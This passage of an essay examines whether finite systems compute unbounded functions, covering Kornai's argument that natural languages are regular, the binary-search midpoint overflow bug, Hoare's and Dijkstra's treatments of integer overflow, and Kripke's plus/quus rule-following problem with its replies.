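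In *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Kornai makes the stronger claim that natural languages themselves are regular, meaning that for each language some finite automaton accepts all of its sentences and nothing else. He gives three arguments.

The first argument appeals to simplicity. Chomsky's proof that English is not regular assumes that embedding can go to any depth, and Kornai denies that speakers' behavior supports this. "The boss editor authors the newspaper hired liked hates laughed" has four nouns and four verbs, so on that assumption it should be a sentence. Adding "cursed" at the end gives it one verb too many, yet experiments by Miller and Isard, and later by Marks, indicate that speakers react to both strings in the same way. Without unlimited embedding, a finite automaton can handle everything else that makes sentences long, such as lists and clauses added at the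 end.

However, both of Miller and Chomsky's devices would lead us to expect that speakers react alike beyond their range, so this doesn't favour the one built for small cases. Kornai also discusses an observation by the linguist Matthews that points to the other device. People typically reject "the editor authors the newspaper hired liked laughed" when it comes early in a list of test sentences, but accept it after they have seen a version with "whom" and "the" added. Kornai attributes this to the test and would shuffle the sentences. Still, a speaker who had the rule but missed the analysis would behave this way, and so would one who learned something from the clearer sentence.

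Kornai's second argument is that the brain is a finite automaton, because each neuron can be modeled as one and a finite collection of finite automata is itself a finite automaton. He allows $10^8$ relevant cells with up to $10^3$ states each, which gives fewer than $10^{10^9}$ states. But by the same reasoning, a laptop running any adding program is also a finite automaton. The dispute is over whether the states arise from a few rules and a memory store, and counting them doesn't settle that.

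The third argument gives a much smaller number. Kornai estimates that a language has at most $10^4$ classes of words and claims that a speaker can always complete an unfinished sentence in four words or fewer. Working back from the end of the sentence, four steps with at most $10^4$ possibilities each give at most $10^{16}$ states. After "the rat the cat the dog the man", a speaker needs four verbs, for instance "saw bit chased died". A fifth noun would need a fifth verb, so Kornai has to deny that five stacked nouns can begin a sentence. His estimate therefore assumes a limit of three embeddings, the same limit that Karlsson found in writing, and cannot be evidence for it.

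Kornai's remarks on learning help his opponents. To work out an arbitrary automaton of the size he has in mind, a child would have to ask at least $10^{12}$ questions, and nobody can ask more than $10^6$ in a lifetime. He infers that human languages form a small subclass of the regular ones. One can also infer that a child has to apply what she learns about one state to many others, which is possible with a grammar of a few rules but not with a device that treats each case separately.

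Luuk and Luuk (2012), in *Natural language*, go further than Kornai and argue that a language is a finite set, because everything people will ever say or write is finite, as is the part of the universe that can support computation. They accept that people know they could always add another clause, but call this merely the ability to imagine going on forever. They also argue that the brain does not need recursion (a procedure that calls itself), because iteration (a loop) can do the same thing. Their example is a loop that puts an A before a string and a B after it, $n$ times, which produces $n$ A's followed by $n$ B's.

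This kind of finiteness doesn't help classify anyone, since a general adding program also prints only finitely many sums before its computer breaks. The loop also needs memory, because it keeps the whole string and adds to both ends. A speaker can't put a word in front of what she has already said, so to say the A's first and then the right number of B's, she has to remember how many A's there were, whether she uses a loop or a procedure that calls itself.

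### Extra memory or extra teaching?

Craun and Freedle (1969), in *Observations With Self-Embedded Sentences Using Written Aids*, appear to have run the added-memory test on people. People given written aids did much better at working out who did what in complex embedded sentences. Many of them had perfect scores, while people without aids scored close to the minimum. Larkin and Burns cite a 1970 article by Craun and Freedle with the same title for the effect of "written aids to memory".

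The aids, however, were themselves embedded sentences, constructed to help people discover the structure of harder ones. Such examples are a form of instruction, so the result is confounded as a test of added memory. But an example sentence does not enlarge anyone's working memory, so if the aided readers reached perfect scores, a shortage of memory was probably not the main thing holding back the unaided readers.

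Larkin and Burns report mixed results from attempts to teach people embedded syntax. Stolz (1967) found that teaching it did not radically improve comprehension. Blaubergs and Braine (1974) taught the structure first and then asked questions about the sentences. Their subjects did worse on embedded than on right-branching sentences only when there were three or more subject-object phrases. Teaching may therefore raise the limit without removing it, as one would expect if people lack both practice and memory capacity.

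Karlsson found that writers reach three levels of centre-embedding, while speakers hardly reach two. This looks like the added-memory test on whole populations, since a writer has the page in front of her and as much time as she wants. But a writer also revises and copies other writers. Karlsson traces multiple centre-embedding to the long, carefully balanced sentences of Aristotle, Cicero and Livy. Schools and readers passed that style on, so writing gave people new models to imitate as well as extra memory.

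The digit lists of Larkin and Burns give a much clearer case. Anyone who writes down ten digits can join the first to the last and work inwards, and can do the same with a hundred. Writing the digits down supplies no part of the rule. An equivalent test for sentences would give readers a pencil and printed sentences of increasing depth, and ask them to join nouns to verbs without examples or hints. If they could do it at depth two and continue to depth six, the case for a general rule would be strong. The sentences would also have to avoid clues such as cats that chase rats, which let readers guess the pairs from the meaning.

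### Sums in the head

Mental arithmetic makes a better test, because one can work out how much the method requires a person to remember. Luuk and Luuk take 4555 + 7884 as an example. Someone who hears the two numbers and adds them column by column from the right starts with eight digits in mind. Each column uses up two digits and produces one digit of the answer, along with a carry. After two columns she has 45 and 78 left to add, 39 as the end of the answer, and a carry of 1, which makes seven items. For two numbers of $n$ digits, the number of items after $k$ columns is

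$$2(n-k) + k + 1 = 2n - k + 1$$

so the load is never more than $2n$, its size at the start.

If the numbers stay in view on a printed page, she only has to remember the answer so far and the carry, at most $n + 1$ items. If she is also allowed to write down each digit of the answer, she only has to remember the carry, however long the numbers are. So a person with room for six items who always uses the column method should manage three-digit sums when she hears them, five-digit sums when she sees them, and sums of any length with a pencil, apart from slips. If her range grew in these steps, that would be hard to explain except by one general method with different amounts of room. Larkin and Burns suggested extending their technique to mental arithmetic. Here that would mean a control task in which people hold and replace the same number of items without adding.

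Written addition already comes close to passing the added-memory test. An adult who learned it at school with three-digit numbers can add forty-digit numbers without further teaching, given more paper and patience. Her schooling doesn't count as additional instruction because it came before the test. Unlike the grammar of English, the procedure is also something she can usually state, including the step "go on to the next column until there are none left".

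Her success on paper may not show how she adds in her head, because paper may change the method. Many people add in their heads from the left. For 4555 + 7884, they add 4500 + 7800 to get 12,300, then 55 + 84 to get 139, and combine the two to get 12,439. Given a pencil, the same people write the numbers one above the other and start from the right. They have then switched to a different procedure rather than used the first one with more room. This matters little for 4555 + 7884, because both methods are general. It matters more for 7 + 8, which most adults remember. Their written work shows that they have a general procedure for addition, but they still got the answer 15 from a small memorized table.

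## Is a program that overflows still the algorithm it was written to be?

A program overflows when a result is too large for the fixed number of bits reserved for it. We can read the program's steps and see exactly where it goes wrong, whereas we have to infer a person's mental method from her answers and written work. Even so, programmers disagree about whether such a program is correct.

A group of 32 bits has $2^{32}$, or 4,294,967,296, possible states. A signed 32-bit integer uses half of them for negative numbers, so it ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Most hardware handles a result outside this range by wraparound, adding or subtracting 4,294,967,296 until the result is back inside, so the largest number plus 1 gives the smallest. In *A Short Introduction to the Art of Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1971) warned programmers to keep such limits in mind, because larger integers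 need special measures that use more computing resources.

The wrong answers can look ordinary. *Outer Billiards on the Penrose Kite* (2011), a work of mathematics that relies on computer calculations, reports that 100,000 × 100,000 came out as 1,410,065,408. That is the true product, ten billion, minus twice 4,294,967,296. Factorials also go wrong without any obvious sign. The product of the whole numbers from 1 to 12 is 479,001,600, which fits, but the product from 1 to 13 is 6,227,020,800, which wraps to 1,932,053,504.

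### Bentley's proof and Bloch's bug

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array (a numbered row of entries). It compares the value with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats on the other half. Jon Bentley published a version in *Programming Pearls*, proved it correct and then tested it. Two decades later Joshua Bloch, a software engineer at Google, reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that it contained a bug. Bloch had written a version with the same bug for Java's standard library, where it went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

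The bug is in the line that finds the middle, `mid = (low + high) / 2`, where `low` and `high` are the first and last positions still to be searched. Suppose a search covers only positions 1,200,000,000 to 1,500,000,000 of an array. The middle is 1,350,000,000, but the sum, 2,700,000,000, is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, so it wraps to −1,594,967,296. Half of that is −797,483,648, and no array has such a position.

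The sum is never more than twice the last position, so short arrays are safe. Bloch says the bug can appear in arrays of $2^{30}$ elements (roughly a billion) or more. Strictly, the smallest such array has $2^{30} + 1$ elements, because with $2^{30}$ the largest possible sum is $2^{31} - 2$, which fits. Nobody in the 1980s had arrays of that size to test on. Even in arrays large enough to overflow, only some searches fail. If the last position is 1,500,000,000, the first midpoint is 750,000,000, which is correct. A search that continues in the upper half overflows at the next step, because 750,000,001 + 1,500,000,000 is too large, while one that continues in the lower half never does.

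Bloch's repair is `mid = low + (high - low) / 2`. In the example, `high - low` is 300,000,000, and adding half of that to `low` gives 1,350,000,000. *Automatic Repair of Overflowing Expressions with Abstract Interpretation* (2013) calls a change of this kind a verified repair, meaning that the new expression equals the old one over the mathematical integers but does not overflow on the machine. By this standard, a repair has to preserve the mathematical reading.

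### Sound algorithm or incorrect program?

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, holds that the program was wrong all along. He argues that a program is correct only if it works on actual machines, with all their limits, and not just in an idealized model. He also points out that `low`, `high` and the midpoint are all within range, so nothing about the problem justifies the overflow. In a language that lets array indices start at any number, the program can fail on an array of only ten entries if they are numbered from 2,000,000,000. The limit is therefore on the magnitude of the indices, although it looks like a limit on length if every array starts at zero.

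In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) says that someone who proves a program correct for perfect arithmetic should not be surprised if it goes wrong on imperfect arithmetic. He recommends stating which properties of the arithmetic the proof relies on. His example is a program that finds the remainder of a division. For 100 divided by 7, it doubles 7 until it passes 100, at 112, then works back down, subtracting 56, 28 and 14 to leave 2. If the number to be divided is $a$, the proof needs exact integer arithmetic only from 0 to $2a$. A proof for binary search on $n$ entries similarly needs exact arithmetic up to $2(n-1)$.

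On this reading, Bentley's proof was valid, but one of its premises was false for 32-bit machines. He suspected this. In his original 1983 article, which Meyer quotes, he called the proof "still unfinished by some standards" and asked how one would prove the absence of errors such as word overflow.

Dijkstra was inclined to blame the machine. The historian of computing who blogs as egdaylight retells Dijkstra's example of an adder that takes one microsecond per addition, except when the sum is a prime multiple of 7, when it takes far longer. Programmers would have to think about particular values to avoid the slow sums. Dijkstra concluded that an implementation is inadequate when it denies its users a vital abstraction, in this case the freedom to ignore particular values. A number type that fails above two billion also takes away some of that freedom. The defence of such a type is that it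 is fast, uses few resources and has public limits.

The two sides agree about what the program does. Much of their disagreement is about whether they are judging the algorithm or the program. The algorithm has a step for looking at the middle entry, and none of its steps involve 32-bit integers. The Java program does involve them, because it declares its positions as `int`, which in Java always means a signed 32-bit integer. So the algorithm is sound, and the program implements it incorrectly.

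The more important fact for competence is that the program contains a general procedure. If an engineer stores the sum in 64 bits, the same comparisons and halving work on any array that fits in a computer. The program therefore passes the added-memory test, if widening a number counts as adding memory.

### What the adder computes

Suppose the builder of the adding circuit from the first section leaves out the wire for the last carry. The circuit then gives 300 for 700 + 600. It is wrong on 499,500 of the million possible questions if it is supposed to do ordinary addition, but right on all of them if it is supposed to do addition modulo 1000, which keeps only the remainder after division by 1000.

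A 32-bit adder works in the same way with binary digits. It drops the carry out of the last column, so it outputs the sum modulo $2^{32}$ for all $2^{64}$ pairs of inputs. The same circuit diagram explains both the outputs that match the ordinary sum and those that don't. Whether the adder fails when the sum overflows depends on whether we expect it to compute addition or addition modulo $2^{32}$, and Kripke questions whether anything about a finite machine settles which function we should expect it to compute.

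Programmers can use modular addition to get correct answers from additions and subtractions that overflow along the way, as long as the true final result is in range. For example, 2,000,000,000 + 1,500,000,000 − 1,600,000,000 overflows at the first step, giving −794,967,296. Subtracting 1,600,000,000 then overflows in the other direction and wraps to 1,900,000,000, the correct answer.

Bloch's other repair for Java, `(low + high) >>> 1`, also depends on wraparound. It keeps the overflowing addition and changes only the halving. The operator `>>>` shifts the 32 bits one place to the right and fills the gap with a 0, which halves the number the bits represent when read as unsigned. Read that way, the bits of −1,594,967,296 represent 2,700,000,000, and half of that is 1,350,000,000. The 32 bits held the correct sum, and the error came from reading them as a signed number.

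One repair changes the addition and the other changes the division, so we can't tell from the repairs which step was at fault. In his 1976 talk *The Effective Arrangement of Logical Systems*, Dijkstra discusses a flawed version of his remainder program that can also be mended in either of two places. He says that the program as a whole is wrong, but that we can't say which part is wrong until someone states what each part has to achieve. Here, the addition failed if it was specified to produce the ordinary sum, but the division failed if the addition was specified to produce the sum modulo $2^{32}$.

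### How Hoare and Dijkstra separate program from machine

The British computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, listed nine axioms of arithmetic, such as $x + y = y + x$. They are true of the infinite set of non-negative integers, and also of the finite sets that computers handle. He then offered a choice of extra axioms for what happens when a program adds 1 to the largest number, max:

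- Under the strict interpretation, max + 1 does not exist, and a program that tries to compute it never completes the operation.
- Under the firm boundary, max + 1 = max.
- Under modulo arithmetic, max + 1 = 0.

If the largest number is 3, then 2 + 3 has no result under the strict interpretation, equals 3 under the firm boundary and equals 1 under modulo arithmetic. Signed integers follow a variant of modulo arithmetic in which they wrap to the most negative number instead of 0.

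A proof that uses only the nine common axioms holds on all these machines, and Hoare gave such a proof for a program that divides by repeated subtraction. To divide 100 by 7, the program subtracts 7 fourteen times and keeps count, so it never holds a number larger than 100. Dijkstra's faster program has to reach 112 for the same division. Two correct methods for the same function can therefore need different ranges of integers, as Bloch's two midpoint formulas do.

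If a proof needs one of the extra axioms about overflow, Hoare requires the programmer to list it as a condition for using the program. Whether a given machine meets that condition is a separate question from whether the proof is correct. An attempt to prove that `(low + high) / 2` lies between `low` and `high` would have failed under both the firm boundary and modulo arithmetic. Hoare said that such a failed proof shows in advance that a program depends on its machine. His method could have exposed the midpoint bug 37 years before Bloch wrote about it.

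Dijkstra's chapter *On avoiding the infinite* separates them in another way, by considering only computations that finish. Such a computation handles finitely many numbers, one of which is the largest, so some finite machine would be big enough for it. The required size depends on the input, and no single machine is big enough for every input. Dijkstra presents this as a middle course between two extreme views that he rejects. One treats a computer as nothing more than a finite automaton, which is true but of little use, since it has too many states for anyone to see it repeat itself. The other imagines an unlimited machine, which nobody can build.

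Miller and Chomsky's construction has the same form, since every sentence has some depth $m$ sufficient for it. In both cases a finite text determines what each larger machine would do, including machines nobody has built. So one can call a program a general procedure without believing in infinite memory.

A proof can also cover the machine's limits. *Order Maintenance in Worst-Case Constant Time, Verified* (2026) models a computer with $w$-bit words, on which any value too large for a word is a machine error, and its proofs rule out such errors. *A benchmark for C program verification* (2019) shows that a factorial program with 32-bit integers can require either that $n$ is less than 13 or that the factorial of $n$ is no larger than the largest integer the type can hold. The first condition is easier to check but needlessly strict on a machine with wider integers.

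### Stopping, wrapping and returning garbage

Hoare's three treatments of overflow lead the same calculations to very different ends:

| Treatment | 2,000,000,000 + 1,500,000,000 | Then subtract 1,600,000,000 | Midpoint of 1,200,000,000 and 1,500,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integers | 3,500,000,000 | 1,900,000,000 | 1,350,000,000 |
| Strict | no result | no result | no result |
| Firm boundary | 2,147,483,647 | 547,483,647 | 1,073,741,823 |
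| Wraparound | −794,967,296 | 1,900,000,000 | −797,483,648 |

Strict treatment gives no answer in some cases where wraparound gives the right one, but it never gives a wrong one. Hoare preferred to prove that a program's answers are right if it finishes, and to rely on the machine to warn when a limit forces it to stop. The code behind *Outer Billiards on the Penrose Kite* takes this approach with 64-bit integers. It checks before each operation that the numbers are within safe bounds and interrupts the calculation if they are not.

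Binary search can run forever if sums that are too large are capped at the largest machine integer. The capped sum gives a midpoint that is a real position in the array but is below `low`. If the value being sought is further along, the program moves `low` back to 1,073,741,824, the next sum is capped again, and the midpoint is the same as before. Wraparound can also cause endless loops. *Synthesising Interprocedural Bit-Precise Termination Proofs (extended version)* (2015) notes that some programs finish with mathematical integers but not with machine integers, and that others do the reverse. A loop that counts up until its counter exceeds $n$ never finishes if $n$ is the largest machine integer, because no counter can exceed it.

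In Java, the sum wraps silently, but looking up the resulting negative position causes an error. In C, signed integer overflow is undefined, so the language standard allows anything to happen, although most hardware wraps. Bloch had to correct his original C fix in 2008 for this reason.

Dijkstra's talk compares such policies for a simpler device, a printer with 27 legal commands, each coded in five bits. Five bits allow 32 codes, so five are meaningless. A printer that jams on a meaningless code is dangerous, and one that ignores the code hides a mistake, so Dijkstra recommends protecting the printer and signalling an error.

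The way a device fails is also evidence about its method for someone who cannot see inside it. A wrapped sum or product differs from the true one by a multiple of 4,294,967,296. The factorial above is off by that amount, and the product of 100,000 and 100,000 by twice that. Someone who noticed this could infer that the device had done the arithmetic correctly and lost only the leading binary digits. An error message shows where the limit is but reveals little about the method, and garbage reveals neither.

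### Why the verdict is easy for programs

We can reach a verdict on binary search because we have a specification, readable source code and a number type that we can replace. Dijkstra describes a case with no specification. In the original design of the IBM 650, an early computer, a short loop blew a fuse. The manual didn't mention this, and some programmers ran the loop on purpose to get more time to think, since the repair time extended their reservation. The maintenance engineer could say that everyone knew about the loop and should avoid it, while the programmers could say that nothing in the manual allowed a fuse to blow. Dijkstra's point is that neither the hardware nor the software could be proved wrong until someone decided what the machine was supposed to do.

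A researcher who trains a network on sums of up to eight digits can take ordinary addition as the specification and mark the network's twelve-digit answers wrong. But the training examples fit ordinary addition and also any function that differs from it only on longer sums. A program's code shows how its steps continue beyond the cases anyone has tried. A network's weights can be inspected too, but we can seldom identify steps in them.

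Testing cannot make up for this. Dijkstra calculated that trying every input of a multiplier for 27-bit numbers would take more than 10,000 years, and concluded that nobody can establish a device's correctness without looking at its structure. Bloch adds that a proof is not enough either, since Bentley had proved his program correct and it still failed.

The number type is the hardest of the three to match in a network. Networks store their numbers with limited precision, which engineers can raise, and for some networks that have learned to count this may be the limit that matters. But Shintani's small transformer failed on sums it could otherwise do when they were written with an extra zero, even though none of the numbers was too large to store. An engineer can repair binary search by storing one number in a wider type because she knows which number overflowed. To say that a network has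 the right algorithm and merely overflows, someone first has to find which part of the network overflows.

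## Does anything about a finite machine settle which unbounded function it computes?

Programmers can call an overflow an error because somebody has said what the program is supposed to compute. The philosopher Saul Kripke asked what would make such a statement true. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings, he argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that the facts about a finite person fit many unbounded functions equally well. He later extended the argument to machines. If he is right, nothing about the adding program from the first section makes it an adder that runs out of room rather than a device that correctly computes some strange function.

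### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57, gets 125 and checks it. A sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer, given what she meant by "+" in the past. Perhaps she meant quus, a function that Kripke defined as

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

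All her earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit plus, but 68 ⊕ 57 is 5. She can't say she once told herself to answer 125 here, since she had never thought about this sum. If she says she meant to go on as before, the sceptic replies that someone who meant quus would also be going on as before by answering 5.

The sceptic allows the speaker to know everything about her past behaviour and state of mind, so he isn't asking for better evidence. He asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant plus. If none of them does, there was never a fact to discover about what she meant.

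One answer appeals to dispositions, meaning what a person or machine would do if given a certain input, even if nobody ever supplies it. On this view, the woman was disposed to answer 125 all along, so she did not mean quus. Kripke's reply, known as the finitude problem, is that her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too large for anyone to take in, and he himself might die of old age "before the questioner completes his question". So the sceptic only has to move the cutoff, picking a function that gives the ordinary sum for every pair she could handle and something else, or nothing, for all others. Her dispositions fit this capped addition exactly as well as they fit plus.

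The table, the circuit and the program are disposed to add the same million pairs. These dispositions fit both ordinary addition and a capped addition that has no value when either number is above 999. If the machine computes ordinary addition, its failure on 1204 + 87 is a shortfall. If it computes the capped function, it is right to print nothing, because that function has no value for this pair.

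### Breakdowns and competence

The program determines an answer for every pair of numbers, but Kripke asks what makes a physical object a machine that runs that program. Jeff Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012) explains that a physical computer only imperfectly realizes the abstract diagram it is supposed to embody, since its parts wear out and its memory fills up. To decide whether a machine has broken down or done what it should, one must already know which program it was running. Some IBM 650 programmers, for example, relied on a loop that blew a fuse, and for their purposes the machine was working properly when the fuse blew.

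According to *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser 2012), Kripke hinted at this application to computers in a footnote of his book and developed it in unpublished lectures. His target was functionalism, which treats a mind as something like a program that could run on different hardware, although Burgess (2016) notes that Kripke never defined the view precisely. In one of his examples, two designers examine a device that has suddenly appeared in front of them. They may disagree about which function it computes, and no physical fact about the device makes either of them right.

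Kripke held that the designer's intentions settle which function an ordinary machine computes. This works for a pocket calculator but not for people, because Kripke's original question was what makes a person, such as the designer, intend plus rather than capped addition.

Kripke saw that his problem affects Chomsky's notion of competence. In one footnote he says that on Wittgenstein's view, attributing a rule to someone neither states a fact nor explains her behaviour, so the use of competence in linguistics "needs serious reconsideration". In another he finds part of Chomsky's view congenial to Wittgenstein's, since Chomsky also held that children extend a small sample of sentences as they do because that is what their species does, not because logic forces them to. Chomsky thought Kripke's critique the most interesting of the general critiques of his programme, and spent a chapter of *Knowledge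 of Language* (1986) answering it.

### Which idealization?

Most people would reply that the woman would add larger numbers correctly if she had more memory and a longer life. Kripke raised two objections to this idealization. First, nobody knows what would happen to someone whose brain was "stuffed with extra brain matter", and she might go mad. Second, if we stipulate that the extra memory lets her carry out her intentions, we assume that she already had a definite intention to add, which is what we were trying to establish.

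Podlaskowski (2012), in *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, calls a version of the second objection the multiplicity problem. We can imagine enlarging a person's memory in many ways. Some would produce a person who adds, and others a person who does something different with large numbers. We can select the adder only by assuming that the original person was adding.

The objections are weaker against the program. Suppose one engineer installs a fourth cell of the same make as the other three, and the program prints 1291 for 1204 + 87. Another installs a board that adds a fourth cell but writes 5 over the result whenever that cell is in use. Both have added memory. It would be circular to prefer the first extension because it gives sums. But we can also prefer it because the new cell is physically like the old ones and only stores a digit, and we can say this without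 mentioning addition. It is also fairly clear what the enlarged machine will do, whereas nobody knows what adding more of the same would amount to in a brain.

However, the enlarged program stops at 9,999, so the sceptic can move the cutoff again. He can do this after every enlargement, because no physical machine has room for all the numbers.

### Columns and carries

Simon Blackburn, in 1984, and Neil Tennant, in 1997, replied that Kripke asks too much of the adder. Tennant, building on a suggestion by Jon Cogburn, thinks that to check whether someone means addition, we need only show her stretches of a written sum, each short enough to take in, and ask whether they are correct. In an example from Podlaskowski, one stretch has 67 above 15. She adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 6, 1 and the carry to get 8. The steps are the same wherever these columns appear in the sum. She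 needs few dispositions, because there are only 200 column cases, plus rules for where to start, how to carry, which way to move and when to stop.

Blackburn similarly holds that a speaker means the function whose answers she would accept if she repeated her procedures often enough, whether or not she is disposed to repeat them that often. On this view, she can have a disposition without having the opportunity to use it.

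This reply distinguishes the three adders. The table produces the whole sum in one step, so it has nothing to repeat. The circuit has the column step but no instruction to repeat it, and the program has both.

Podlaskowski argues that the finitude problem returns in two forms. One is the combination problem, which arises because someone who adds has to take the columns in order. A person with almost no working memory and a wandering attention might manage any single column of a ten-column sum but still lose her place among the columns. Everyone would be in her position with a sum of a trillion columns, so he doubts that anyone has the dispositions to combine the steps in every sum.

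This is a serious difficulty in mental arithmetic but a smaller one on paper, where the next column is always the first one from the right without an answer. She doesn't have to remember how many she has done, so moving on from the trillionth column is no harder than moving on from the tenth.

Podlaskowski's other difficulty, the input problem, concerns words whose use seems to have no small steps. In a standard proof system, anyone who has established the sentences *p* and *q* may infer "*p* and *q*". If *p* would take longer than a lifetime to read, he says, no part of this step is small enough for a person to handle. But she could copy *p* one symbol at a time and check the copy in the same way, as a Turing machine would. These are small steps repeated in order, so the input problem looks like a version of the combination problem.

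Martin Kusch objected to Blackburn that repetition need not lead to the right result, since a person may become less reliable as she goes on. If she slips at one carry in fifty, she will almost certainly get a sum with a thousand carries wrong. Blackburn therefore has to discount the slips, and he needs a way to identify them that doesn't depend on knowing what she means. It helps that the steps are small, because she can recheck a doubtful column. We can then define a slip, without mentioning addition, as a departure from what she would settle on for that column.

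The sceptic can still propose a function that changes at the trillionth column. Neither the woman adding on paper nor the program keeps count of columns, so the change would have to come from something other than their steps. He may answer that the way the steps have worked so far doesn't guarantee that they would work the same way in later columns. But the same doubt applies to every physical regularity we extend beyond the cases we have observed, not only to adding.

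### Ignoring a limit and removing it

Podlaskowski's answer to both problems, developed with Nicholaos Jones, distinguishes idealization from abstraction. Idealization replaces a quantity with one that the thing doesn't have, as when a physicist treats a pendulum's bob as having no size. Abstraction leaves a quantity out without denying that the thing has it, as when the physicist doesn't mention the pendulum's temperature. We could assign a person many false amounts of memory, but Podlaskowski argues that there is only one way to leave the amount out, so the multiplicity problem doesn't arise. A model of the woman that omits the limits of her memory, attention and lifespan still contains her dispositions for columns, carries and order. She really has these dispositions, so we needn't guess what an enlarged brain would do.

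However, a physicist can ignore temperature because it barely affects how the pendulum swings, whereas the number of memory cells determines whether the program can add 1204 and 87. A model that left out this number would imply nothing about that sum. To derive 1291 from the model, we have to assume that there are enough cells, which is again an idealization. It is a mild one, since it doesn't specify how many cells are enough, but the definition of a general procedure already contains the same condition.

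Someone also has to decide which limits to ignore. Podlaskowski leaves this to empirical research and cites Robert Kowalenko's survey of work on mental arithmetic, which suggests that scientists can isolate some of the subsystems involved from those responsible for memory capacity. It is less clear what to ignore in the circuit. If we treat the number of column-adders as a limit and ignore it, we are left with the column rule and a pattern for passing carries to the left. We would then credit the circuit with addition in general, although it fails the added-memory test. If we treat the number as part of the design, we get the same result as the test. Neither choice lets us credit the table with addition in general, because if we ignore the number of its entries, only the lookup procedure is left.

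Neural networks raise a similar worry because, as Fodor and Pylyshyn also held, their memory is not separate from their units and connections. Podlaskowski replies that the brain consists of several subsystems, and that describing only its units and weights leaves out too much. This may answer the worry for people, but it doesn't seem to answer it for artificial networks that consist only of units and weights.

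### The simplest account

*A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* proposes to drop the demand that a speaker get enormous sums right. She means addition if she gives the right sums for all the numbers she can in principle grasp, and addition is the simplest function that fits those answers. Capped addition also fits them, but defining it requires defining addition first and then stating the cap.

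Kripke had already rejected simplicity as a solution. He argued that it can help us choose between hypotheses only once we understand what each one states, and the sceptic asks what fact "she meant plus" could state. The proposal avoids this objection if simplicity is part of what meaning addition consists in, rather than evidence for some further fact. It then has to explain why the simplest function should be the one she meant.

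When applied to behaviour alone, the proposal cannot distinguish the three adders. They give the same million answers, so the same simplest function fits all of them, and even the table would count as computing sums of every size. Nothing about the table other than its answers supports this claim.

Fodor and Pylyshyn use simplicity differently. They say in a footnote that the argument for productive thought need not assume an infinite capacity, because the capacity can follow from the theory that captures the most generalizations with the fewest independent principles. Such a theory can describe the mechanism as well as its answers. In a short description of the program, the number three appears only in the part about memory, while in a description of the circuit it appears in the part about the working components. The table also has a short description, since the entry at row *x*, column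 *y* is *x* + *y*. But no working part of the table makes its entries fit this description, and someone could change one entry without affecting any other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn have a further argument that doesn't require idealizing to unbounded capacity. They point out that the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand related ones, which they call systematicity. No native speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily understand only one of the two, since one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that sentences, and the thoughts they express, are built from recurring parts.

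We can look for shared parts in the adders by putting the same mistake into each. If the table misprints 478 + 356 as 835, exactly one of its million answers is wrong, and 356 + 478 is still right. If the circuit's ones column gives 15 for 8 + 6, the circuit gets 10,000 sums wrong, every sum in which the first number ends in 8 and the second in 6. If the program's column rule contains this mistake, the program gets 20,505 sums wrong, because it uses the same rule for all three columns. These figures are the same if we count errors against capped addition, since all of the sums lie below the cap. They show how many answers depend on each part, but not that the program would keep adding past 999.

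### Abilities without infinity

Unlike the other replies, the philosopher Diego Marconi argues in *How many multiplications can we do?* that our abilities to multiply or to recognize grammatical sentences are not infinitary in any plausible sense. We therefore can't explain why a rule someone knows applies to infinitely many cases by saying that she has an infinite ability.

This seems right for the adders, since all three have the same ability and differ only in what someone has to supply to extend it. On this view, competence cannot be a vast ability that a small memory hides.

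Marconi's position doesn't threaten the notion of a general procedure if we take it as a claim about steps. Bentley's proof covered arrays of every length, though no one supposed that a computer could search them all. But when we say that a person knows such a procedure, we still have to answer Kripke's question of what makes it that procedure she knows and not one with a cap.

### A wire that carries ten pulses

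Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, extends the argument by building on an example that Stabler devised in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) as part of a reply to Kripke. In the example, someone sends a number of voltage pulses into a wire and the same number comes out at the other end, so the wire seems to compute the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives.

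Ramos-Díaz supposes that the wire can carry at most ten pulses, and that nothing comes out if more go in. If we count no output as 0, the wire also fits a function he calls quidentity, which returns the number itself up to ten and 0 for anything larger. (His formula gives 0 for ten as well, but the argument needs the change to come after ten.) People on a planet where quidentity was the ordinary function would call this wire an excellent quidentity device, while people on Earth would call a physically identical wire a limited identity device.

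Ramos-Díaz argues that if physical facts alone made the wire compute a function, they would make it compute both of these. But for the input 11, the output should be 11 under one function and 0 under the other, and nothing can follow both rules. He concludes that physical facts alone make the wire compute neither. He extends this to every finite mechanism, and infers that because people follow definite rules, they must have capacities that are not purely physical.

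Stabler defined computing in terms of what physical laws guarantee. On his definition, a system computes a function if, operating normally for long enough, it would go from the states that represent each input to the states that represent the correct output. If someone improved the wire, it would keep sending out as many pulses as it received. Ramos-Díaz, following Buechner, objects that "normal" begs the question, because in a quidentity device silence after eleven pulses is normal and sending out eleven pulses would be a malfunction.

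The objection is fair as far as the word "normal" goes, but much of Stabler's point doesn't depend on that word. Suppose the wire stops because it overheats after the tenth pulse. People on both planets can agree about this and that a thicker wire would carry eleven. Now suppose another wire stops because a counter opens a switch after the tenth pulse. A thicker wire would still stop at ten, and someone would have to remove the counter to get an eleventh pulse through. The two devices respond identically to every input but differ physically, and this difference doesn't depend on what anyone intended.

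However, we can't tell from the physics whether stopping at ten is a mistake, since a designer might have chosen the first wire because it overheats. Kripke made a similar point about people. We can use a woman's disposition to answer 125 to predict what she will say, but not to show that she ought to say it.

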